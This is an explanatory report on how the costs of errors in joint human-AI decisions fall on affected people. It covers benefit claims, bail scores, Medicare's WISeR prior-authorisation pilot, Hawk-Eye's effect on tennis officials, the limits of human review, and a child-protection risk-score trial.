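# Who bears the cost of errors in joint human-AI decisions, and how that burden can be shifted

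## Joint decisions, their errors and the people who bear them

A joint human-AI decision is one shaped by both an AI system's output and a person's judgement, whichever comes last. Public agencies, insurers, courts, hospitals and employers now make such decisions about benefits, medical care, liberty, work and children. In this report, the deploying organisation is the body that uses the AI system to decide, the vendor is the company that supplies or runs the system, and the affected person is the one whose money, care, liberty, job or family the decision concerns. Some of these decisions will be wrong under any arrangement. The affected person often bears the loss until someone else notices and corrects the error, and may have the fewest means of contesting it. Rules on review, appeal, interim payment and liability determine who bears the loss and for how long, and institutions can change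 those rules.

### Four forms of joint decision

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by a causal test of whether the process would yield a decision if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would and the person can only stop or alter the result. A compulsory signature makes a gate even when the signer barely reads the file, whereas a short period in which an official may veto an automatic decision makes a switch. When there are too few staff, decisions queue at a gate but pass through a switch unchecked. The real decision may also come before the last signature. Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

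In the most familiar of four common arrangements, the AI advises and a person decides. Many American judges, for example, decide whether to release a defendant after seeing a risk score from an instrument such as COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such scores and finds that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override the recommendations. This arrangement leaves the human to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) traces this weakness to the person judging only after seeing the machine's answer.

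Elsewhere the AI sorts cases and a person sees only some of them. For example, an employer's software ranks job applications and a recruiter reads the top of the list. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, mention a CV-screening system developed by Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. If such a system wrongly ranks an applicant low, a person may never read the application, in which case no reviewer (the person who checks, approves or overrides an AI output) can catch the mistake. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes medical imaging systems that classify some images alone and defer others to an expert.

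The AI may also draft a decision for a person to approve. Nevada's employment agency adopted this approach for appeals over unemployment benefits, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A human referee hears the case. A Google-run tool then reads the evidence and the law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes, which the referee must sign. Checking the draft can take another 10 to 30 minutes. Under the contract, state workers must judge at least nine in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct for it to meet the standard, and officials want somewhat better. At that minimum, one ruling in ten would be wrong unless the referee caught the error. The procedure does not require claimants' consent.

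A person can also decide first and have the AI check the decision. In Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health, clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, type up a consultation and a tool called AI Consult flags possible mistakes. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant whose heart defect a specialist then confirmed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not significant. A check can help individual patients, such as this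 infant, without changing the average outcome enough for a trial of that size to detect.

### Errors against the person and in the person's favour

An error against the person is a wrong decision that harms the person it affects, such as when the agency refuses a valid claim or the police arrest the wrong man. An error in the person's favour benefits that person at the expense of others, such as when the agency pays an invalid claim. The usual statistical terms, false positive and false negative, are poor substitutes because their meanings can reverse between settings. For Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a "positive" is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, so a false positive can put a harmless person in jail. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive when it benefits the person it concerns, so the same wrongful detention is a false negative. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) keeps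 the usual definitions and advises evaluators to watch false negatives in programmes that assist people and false positives in programmes that punish them.

Identifying either kind of error requires a standard of correctness. A second, more thorough examination can supply one for a benefit claim, but nobody can observe what would have happened if a jailed defendant had been released. Even where a standard exists, official counts may capture one kind of error better than the other. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a specialist team re-examine a random sample of benefit claims every year. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments at £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of spending, for the financial year ending in 2026, and underpayments at £1.2 billion. More than two thirds of the overpayments are classed as suspected or evident fraud. After recoveries, taxpayers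 had lost £8.6 billion. These figures cover the whole benefit system, whether or not AI played any part. But DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes a sample of claims in payment, which seems to exclude people whose entire claim was wrongly refused, and the statistics apparently give no estimate of what those people lost.

In child protection, one decision can affect several people with conflicting interests. Suppose a worker receives a report of abuse, sees a risk score, and wrongly decides to leave the family alone. The parents escape an intrusive inquiry, but the child stays in danger. If the worker wrongly removes the child, both the parents and the child suffer. Anyone who counts such errors therefore has to say whose harm they are counting. The formal model in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithmic tool for child-protection workers,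 concerns harm to the child, whereas a count of needless investigations would measure something else.

How an organisation uses a prediction matters as much as the prediction's accuracy. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two tools from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. The AFST helps staff screen reports of maltreatment, and its false alarms and missed cases can both have severe consequences. Hello Baby directs offers of support to families with newborns. A false alarm there leads to an unnecessary offer of help, and a family that the tool misses still receives the basic services open to everyone. Moderate accuracy may therefore be tolerable for Hello Baby but unacceptable for the AFST.

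### The life of an error

An error that goes the whole way passes through five steps, and the loss can sit with different people at each.

| Step | What happens | Who may carry a cost |
|---|---|---|
| It takes effect | A payment stops, a treatment does not start, an arrest goes ahead | The affected person; after an error in the person's favour, a third party or the taxpayer |
| Someone notices it | A person realises that the decision may be wrong | The affected person, who spends time finding out; the front-line worker, who may take the blame |
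| Someone contests it | A person asks for a fresh decision | The affected person, who gathers evidence; the deploying organisation, which must answer; the taxpayer, who funds public tribunals |
| Someone corrects it | A new decision replaces the old one | The deploying organisation, or the taxpayer behind it, which pays what it owed |
| Someone compensates for it | A payment covers harm that the correction left in place | The deploying organisation, the vendor if contract or law makes it liable, or the taxpayer; if nobody pays, the affected person |

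Many errors are never contested, because people who gain from a mistake have little reason to contest it and those who lose may not know it happened. The first bearer is whoever carries the loss from the moment the error takes effect until it is corrected, and the interim loss is the harm suffered in that period. A later payment can shift the financial loss to someone else, but by then the first bearer has already suffered the interim loss.

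In a hypothetical case, a disabled woman claims a benefit of 900 a month. The agency's AI system overlooks a specialist's letter when it reads her medical file and wrongly drafts a refusal, which a caseworker approves. From the first month, she borrows 300 at 3% a month, leaves 250 of her rent unpaid and goes without 350 worth of food, heating and physiotherapy. She bears the cost first, but her landlord, a third party, bears a growing share as the unpaid rent builds up. Meanwhile, the agency keeps the 900 a month it owes her and pays no interest on it.

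In the second month an adviser at a charity spots the missing letter. She appeals and spends several days collecting records, and the agency assigns staff to the case. At the end of the eighth month the agency reverses the refusal and pays 7,200 in arrears, after which its books no longer show the error.

The late payment still leaves her with a loss. She repays the 2,400 she borrowed, plus 324 in simple interest, and the 2,000 she owes in rent, plus 200 in late fees. That leaves her 2,276, but she went without 2,800 worth of things. The payment has restored the benefit and covered the principal of both debts, but she still bears the 524 in interest and fees. If the agency added interest at 5% a year, she would get another 135, only about a quarter of the 524, because she borrows on far worse terms than the agency does. Money in the ninth month can also buy physiotherapy from then on, but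 it cannot undo the harm to her condition in the meantime. If the landlord had evicted her in the sixth month, the late payment would not have restored her tenancy. Only the fifth step, compensation, could address these losses, and nobody takes that step in her case.

People who appeal decisions on American disability benefits can wait years for a final answer. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers about 9 million appeals from 2008 to 2019, in which people rather than AI systems made the decisions. Among people who filed claims in 2015 and appealed, the median time from claim to final decision was 839 days. Of those whose appeals had ended, 49% received benefits, though some may have qualified only because their health declined while they waited. About 48,000 people went bankrupt while waiting between 2014 and 2019, and 109,725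 died before a final decision between 2008 and 2019. GAO did not test whether the wait contributed to the bankruptcies and had no information on causes of death, so these totals do not show that the wait caused either.

*Does Delay Cause Decay?* provides firmer evidence of cause by using the US agency's random assignment of applicants to examiners who work at different speeds. Slower processing lowered applicants' employment and earnings for several years, a loss that back payments of benefit do not make up for. The findings on health are mixed. Prenovitz (2016) found that longer waits led people to rate their own health as worse but made them less likely to have gone without mental health care because of its cost. *How Do People with Disabilities Cope While Waiting for Disability Insurance Benefits?* found that, of five ways of getting by, food assistance responded most to longer waits,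 so one public programme pays for another's delay. Some applicants interviewed for a study described in Public Health Post's *The Cost of Waiting* took physically demanding jobs while they waited, which risked worsening the health problems that had led them to apply.

### High stakes and unequal burdens

How consequential a decision is depends on the size of the possible loss, how easily it can be reversed, and how much the affected person depends on the decider. A large loss that someone can quickly reverse may do less damage than a small one that leads to an eviction. A borrower turned down by one bank can try another, whereas a disability claimant has only one agency. The EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which takes effect for the Act's listed high-risk uses on 2 December 2027, sets criteria that the European Commission must weigh when it considers extending that list. They include the intensity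 of the harm, whether people can reasonably opt out, the imbalance of power between them and the deploying organisation, and how easily the outcome can be corrected. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

Canada's federal government applies a similar idea through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a compulsory questionnaire that places automated decision systems on four impact levels, partly by the duration and reversibility of the decision. Earlier guidance from the Secretariat put "reversible and brief" decisions at the bottom of the scale and "irreversible and perpetual" ones at the top. The invented claimant shows the difficulty with any such scale. An agency can easily reverse a refusal of 900 a month, and for a claimant with savings the refusal might remain a brief inconvenience. A tenant without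 savings may suffer consequences that reversing the decision does not undo.

Comparing error rates across groups is therefore not enough to show who bears the harm. The rates often differ, and sometimes they must. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score for two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people have the trait that the score predicts. With one threshold for everybody, the system wrongly flags 26.7% of those without the trait in the first group and 9.3% in the second, and it misses 28.2% and 52.6% of those who have it. If a flag leads to detention, people in the first group are more often harmed by being wrongly flagged, whereas if it leads to an offer of help, people in the second group are more often harmed by being missed. Separate thresholds can equalise error rates, but they make the system worse in other respects.

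Suppose an agency equalizes its error rates, wrongly refusing 5% of valid claims in each of two groups. In both groups, 50 of every 1,000 people with valid claims lose 900 a month. Most people in the first group have savings or a working spouse, and can afford to keep an appeal going. Most in the second resemble the disability applicants described in Equitable Growth's *The effects of disability programs on financial outcomes in the United States*, many of whom are already at risk of bankruptcy or of losing their homes when they apply. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues on philosophical grounds that disadvantaged people are the least able to absorb the consequences when AI-shaped choices go wrong, and the arithmetic of rent and interest supports the same conclusion. Disadvantaged people also face more of these decisions. As Cofone and Strandburg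 observe, many government decisions, from benefit awards to pretrial detention, mainly affect people with little power, so even a system with equal error rates will make most of its errors among them.

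## How decision thresholds and incentives select which errors are made

No score separates every valid claim from every invalid one, so a deploying organisation has to choose a threshold, the score or probability of invalidity at which it refuses a claim. With a given AI system, a higher threshold leads the organisation to refuse fewer valid claims and accept more invalid ones. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses, knowingly or not, how losses are divided between claimants and everyone else.

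### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is invalid, A the cost of refusing a valid claim and F the cost of paying an invalid one. A refusal is a mistake only if the claim is valid, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. A payment is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pF. Refusing is cheaper when (1 − p)A is less than pF, which rearranges to:

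p > A / (A + F)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrongful refusal costs 4,000 and a wrongful payment costs 1,000, the agency should refuse a claim only when the probability that it is invalid exceeds 4,000/5,000, or 0.80. It should therefore pay even a claim that is 70% likely to be invalid, because refusing it has an expected cost of 1,200 and paying it has an expected cost of 700.

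If the agency counts only a tenth of A, perhaps because its budget includes the cost of handling appeals but not the claimant's debts or untreated illness, the threshold falls to 400/1,400, or about 0.29. The agency then refuses all the claims whose probability of being invalid is between 0.29 and 0.80, which it would otherwise have paid. If it refuses 1,000 such claims, each 50% likely to be invalid, it avoids 500,000 in wrongful payments and counts 200,000 for wrongful refusals, so by its own reckoning it is 300,000 better off. The wrongful refusals actually cost 2,000,000, and the 500 people with valid claims bear the 1,800,000 that the agency left out.

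An agency can arrive at such a figure without intending any harm. Suppose it pays for a wrongful refusal only when the claimant appeals and wins, and one in ten wrongly refused claimants does so. Even if it pays the full 4,000 every time it loses, its expected cost per wrongful refusal is only 400. A low appeal rate therefore leaves past errors uncorrected and also reduces what new ones cost the agency. A penalty increased to account for undetected errors would push the threshold back towards 0.80.

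The formula works only if the numbers that go into it are accurate. If claims scored at 0.80 are invalid only 60% of the time, the agency will refuse many people it should have paid. The value of A also varies between claimants. It might be 1,000 for someone with savings, which gives a threshold of 0.50, and 9,000 for a tenant close to eviction, which gives 0.90. A single threshold of 0.80 is too generous to the first and too harsh on the second. Separate thresholds would require the agency to know each claimant's finances and would give claimants a reason to overstate their need.

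### What tennis officials did when a machine could overrule them

People who make or approve decisions also have thresholds, even if they never put a number on them, and they may weigh consequences for themselves, such as embarrassment or extra work. This is hard to measure in courts and welfare offices because researchers often cannot tell which decisions were wrong, but in tennis they can. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studies the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm.

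From 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments could challenge an official's call. The officials still called each ball first, without seeing Hawk-Eye's output. If a player challenged a call and Hawk-Eye contradicted it, the call was overturned and a screen showed the mistake to the whole stadium. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge, so the researchers could measure accuracy the same way with and without review. Their sample covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it. They worked out the original calls from ball positions, challenge records and video replays.

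Under review, officials called more of the closest balls "in". Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed in by up to 20 mm, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points, which on its own could be due to chance. But wrong "out" calls fell by 7.7 points among balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line, and the contrast between the two sides of the line was statistically significant.

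Overall accuracy did not fall with review. The error rate on calls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, although the difference was not significant. On the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Apart from those calls, the study does not support the common worry that people take less care when a machine will catch their mistakes.

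Officials probably shifted away from wrong "out" calls because these are harder to correct than wrong "in" calls. After a wrong "in" call, play continues, and a successful challenge ordinarily gives the challenger the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that cannot be resumed, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that ruling too.

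Challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so a wish to avoid correction alone would not explain why umpires shifted toward calling balls in. A senior tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Within matches, umpires tended to avoid repeating the type of mistake a challenge had just exposed, and they adjusted more after a wrong "out" call.

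The change in first calls affected the errors that remained after review, as these unadjusted figures from Almog and colleagues show.

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Wrongly called "in" | Wrongly called "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| First-call errors with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Errors corrected after a challenge | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Errors left standing | 4.10 | 4.92 |

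Both kinds of error eventually became rarer, but an organisation that had tested Hawk-Eye only on old calls would have predicted the wrong mix of errors. That can matter when one error is much worse than the other. Almog and colleagues work through an example in which a wrong "in" call costs $4,000, a wrong "out" call costs $400 and the system costs $50,000 per court per week. The system is worth buying if it is judged on the calls officials made before review, but not if it is judged on the calls they made once it was in place.

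Applying these results to welfare or medicine calls for caution. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and when the researchers compared only events they had observed both with and without it, the contrast across the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer significant. Hawk-Eye is also almost always right about a question with a definite answer. A doctor or caseworker can reasonably dispute the output of a less reliable system, and may be less embarrassed when it contradicts them. A tennis player who suffers from a wrong call can also challenge it within seconds, whereas many wrong benefit decisions go uncontested.

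The direction of the shift does not carry over either. In a benefits agency, reversing a refusal may only take a back payment, whereas recovering an invalid payment can take months of debt collection. Staff who wanted to avoid debt collection would then refuse more claims. Other research gives some support to the more general finding that people adjust their first decisions to the consequences of each kind of mistake. Almog and colleagues cite research in which less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because a false alarm is less serious than a missed case. They also cite work on baseball's 2026 challenge system, in which umpires shifted their thresholds when players' challenges put more pressure on one kind of call.

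### How elections and recommendations change what judges risk

Voters and newspapers can blame a judge for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a defendant the judge jailed would have stayed out of trouble. The judge therefore has a personal incentive to be severe, and if the personal consequences of a mistaken release change, the judge's decisions should change too.

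Elections appear to strengthen judges' incentive to avoid leniency. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman's *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013) examined sentencing in Washington State, where voters elect judges. Sentences for serious crimes were around 10% longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning, and much of the difference came from judges exceeding the range in the state's sentencing guidelines. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that an approaching election can make judges more willing to depart from official advice in the harsher direction, which places the burden on defendants.

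A recommendation can also have the opposite effect by protecting the judge from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already had access to a pretrial risk score for each case. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant has to post to leave jail, if the score was low or moderate. The method of calculating the scores did not change, so if judges used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

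Albright found that lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, relative to high-risk cases, which did not. The policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases, so this requirement may explain some of the increase. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, where the score was close to the line between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to see that they were low-risk. These estimates date from April 2025, and Almog and colleagues cite a March 2026 version that reaches the same conclusion.

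Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a visible mistake. If a judge follows it and the defendant then commits a crime, the people who designed the recommendation share the blame. The results fit this explanation but do not establish the judges' motives, and some judges may have been reluctant to depart from a default. Either way, fewer defendants faced money bail, and the public took on any additional risk from their release. Officials had, in effect, moved the judges' threshold by deciding which scores counted as "moderate".

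A recommendation to detain could presumably encourage harsher decisions by providing the same cover. Albright mentions a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after officials removed recommendations to release people. The predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of removing the recommendations.

### WISeR and payment for refusals

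In a current US health programme, private companies earn money when they refuse a request to approve treatment and the refusal stands. The programme applies to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare has paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to ask permission first. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced AI-assisted prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run until the end of 2031.

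WISeR began with 13 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. CMS considers these services prone to waste or fraud, or often of little value to patients. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) also cites private Medicare plans that used similar technology. Some of these plans reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear criteria.

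A doctor sends a request to the vendor responsible for the state, and the vendor assesses it using AI, with help from clinicians. Doctors may skip this step, but the vendor then reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that GAO concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors.

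Under CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, the vendors are paid nothing for approving a request. For refusing one, a vendor can receive 25% of Medicare's average spending on that treatment in the area, after a discount for savings Medicare was already making before the pilot. The vendor receives nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if a later appeal succeeds. If Medicare spends an average of $4,000 on a treatment and the discount is 10%, a refusal that stands would earn the vendor $900 before any adjustment for quality.

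When a refusal is reversed, the vendor is not paid for it but faces no further penalty. The vendor earns nothing by approving a doubtful request and either $900 or nothing by refusing it, less the cost of processing any resubmission. In the threshold formula, the A that the vendor bears is close to zero, so payment alone would push its threshold close to zero. Other safeguards have to counteract that pressure. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims do not face it in the same way because, as Hanson explains, the government pays them for the cost of their reviews.

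One safeguard is a quality score based on the accuracy and timeliness of the vendor's decisions. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%. A vendor that lost 10% of its pay could make up the difference by issuing about 11% more refusals that aren't overturned. That calculation excludes CMS's stronger options, which are to demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove the vendor from the pilot.

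CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the design by noting that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers, that a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and that CMS audits the vendors' decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss each resubmission with a clinician. A vendor receives at most one payment per patient for a given service but must cover the cost of every resubmission, which CMS believes gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. Doctors and other providers who have submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved can stop asking for permission, which spares them and their patients the delay.

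The argument about resubmissions is strongest when doctors persist. If the doctor or patient gives up after a wrongful refusal, the vendor keeps its payment, and in private Medicare plans people appeal only a small minority of refusals. A formal appeal under WISeR is also risky. The guide describes a route in which the doctor provides the refused treatment, bills Medicare and has the claim denied before appealing, so someone must risk the cost of the treatment. The clinicians who confirm refusals may resist the financial pressure, but they work on behalf of the vendor that receives the payment.

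Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one company, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* put the approval rate in Texas at roughly 62% on first submission and 84% after physician review at the vendor, Cohere Health. Many patients whose treatment was eventually approved therefore had to wait for a second review. The figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, since vendors may also refuse incomplete requests.

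Letters in the records released by Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, confirm that CMS also had concerns. Hanson's account of the letters quotes CMS telling Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". In February CMS had told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although CMS expects vendors to decide within three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Another vendor, Zyter, said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

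Other evidence shows more directly how the delays harm patients. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, and doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democratic critic of the pilot, put the average wait at the University of Washington's medical system at 15 to 20 days in April. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who learned at the clinic that he needed approval for his usual injection. He had to make the trip again and spent ten hours on the road in total. The payment rules do not compensate patients for such losses, even if the vendor eventually approves the treatment.

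The rushed launch also produced errors in the patient's favour. Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. Taxpayers bore the cost of any treatments it approved that Medicare should not have covered.

An early evaluation suggests that the pilot has reduced the use of the targeted services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the study, by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data cover patients with all kinds of insurance, so they do not isolate the effect on Medicare patients.

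Some of the decline may come from doctors who stopped offering a treatment because they expected a refusal or a long wait. Their patients would not appear in any count of refused requests and would have no decision to appeal. Levin-Scherz describes the targeted services as low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. For patients who would not have benefited, the pilot avoided a needless procedure and saved public money. Medicare also saved money on patients who would have benefited, but they bear the harm of going without the procedure. The decline in procedures does not show how many patients are in each group.

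## What human reviewers catch, miss and add

Medicare's WISeR pilot relies on a licensed clinician to review every refusal, and Nevada's unemployment agency relies on a referee to sign every ruling its tool drafts. These reviewers reduce errors only if they reverse more of the system's wrong outputs than correct ones. Research on bail judges suggests that many do not, but a trial in child protection suggests that people and a tool can work well together under the right conditions.

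### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers can intervene usefully only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to fix it. In practice, reviewers need information that the system lacks, time to use it, authority to override the system, and some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Nevada's referees hear the claimant in person and can withhold their signature, but a wrong draft may read as fluently as a right one, so they may have little idea which drafts to check most closely.

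A human reviewer's extra information helps only when it bears on the outcome and the reviewer gives it roughly the right weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge can notice things missing from a risk score's data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness can also sway the decision.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who reverses 60% of the wrong outputs removes 60 errors. If the same reviewer also reverses 5% of the 900 correct outputs, that adds 45 errors, so the total falls from 100 to 85. If the vendor then improves the system so that it gets only 40 claims wrong, a reviewer with the same reversal rates removes 24 errors but adds 48 by reversing 5% of the 960 correct outputs, so the total rises from 40 to 64.

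Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, which rearranges to:

c / w > (1 − e) / e

If a system is right 90% of the time, review reduces total errors only when the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a correct one. If the system is right 96% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely. The reviewer in the example is 12 times as likely, which is enough for the old system but not for the new one.

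However, counting errors treats them all alike. In the earlier threshold example, a wrongful refusal cost 4,000 and a wrongful payment 1,000. If the 24 errors the reviewer removes are all wrongful refusals and the 48 new ones are all wrongful payments, review saves 96,000 and costs 48,000, so it is worth having even though it increases the number of errors. If the reviewer instead removes 24 wrongful payments and adds 48 wrongful refusals, review saves 24,000 and costs 192,000, and claimants with valid claims bear the extra loss.

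A deploying organisation can therefore protect claimants by letting reviewers change only refusals, as with the clinicians in WISeR. Such a reviewer may approve an invalid claim but cannot turn a correct approval into a refusal, so the payer bears the cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

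People can also trust AI too little. In research by Agarwal and colleagues, cited in the same review, radiologists gave too little weight to correct AI predictions. A better AI system also doesn't necessarily lead to better joint decisions. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters who received higher-quality AI advice examined CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters who received deliberately imperfect advice.

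One possible remedy is to make reviewers record a provisional judgement before they see the AI's answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so both c and w in the formula rose. The change made the radiologists more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, so it would help most with a system that is often wrong.

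General warnings also seem to help little. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Boston Consulting Group, 2023) reports an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem that the model tended to get wrong. They performed 23% worse than consultants without it, and even those whom the researchers had warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output. Today's models are far more capable, but a reviewer who has been warned that one output in twenty is wrong still does not know which one.

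### Deciding on a file that a tool assembled

A reviewer can also be misled by what the system leaves out. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a tool called Automated Decision Support to help process disability compensation claims. It searches a veteran's electronic records for evidence about the claimed condition, such as blood-pressure readings for a hypertension claim, and gathers the results for staff, who then decide the claim. In Baum and Laux's terms, the staff are a gate, but the tool has already influenced which evidence they are likely to read.

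Suppose such a tool searches the records of 1,000 veterans with valid claims and misses the decisive document in 50 of them, perhaps because it is a scanned letter from a private doctor. Staff who judge the assembled evidence perfectly will still refuse all 50 claims, and an auditor who checks their decisions against the same evidence will find no errors. Someone has to open the full record or ask the veteran what is missing to discover the mistake.

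The tool may still be an improvement. If hurried staff searching by hand would have missed the decisive document in 80 cases, the tool spares 30 veterans a wrongful refusal. It may also shift the loss from veterans with long, disorganised files to those whose evidence comes from outside the department's hospitals. Comparing overall accuracy would not reveal that shift, nor would any test that treats the assembled file as complete.

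### A risk score that helped child-protection workers

The best evidence that a joint decision can protect people with little power comes from *Better Together?*, a randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and chose about 30%. For a random selection of households, the teams could look up a risk score for each child. The sample contained 4,681 children.

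The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation, which a team member read aloud before anyone looked up the score. The workers had important information that the tool lacked. They were also free to ignore the score, although their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

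Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams chose better which children to investigate, without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, up from 6%.

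The score seems to have helped by summarising a long and messy history, which left workers more time to think about the current allegation. In their notes, they more often mentioned who had custody and what had recently changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where workers recorded uncertainty in their notes.

Access to the score also appears to have spared some Black families a needless investigation. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, while teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. The researchers detected no offsetting increase in harm to low-scoring Black children, but the trial was too small to rule one out. It included 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

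The main health results are also uncertain. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in injury admissions at least this large about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. The combined index only just meets that standard, at 4.6%. All six of its components fell, but none met the standard individually in the full sample. Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, and the trial found no clear change in repeat reports or foster-care placements. One of the tool's developers helped to lead the research programme that included the trial.

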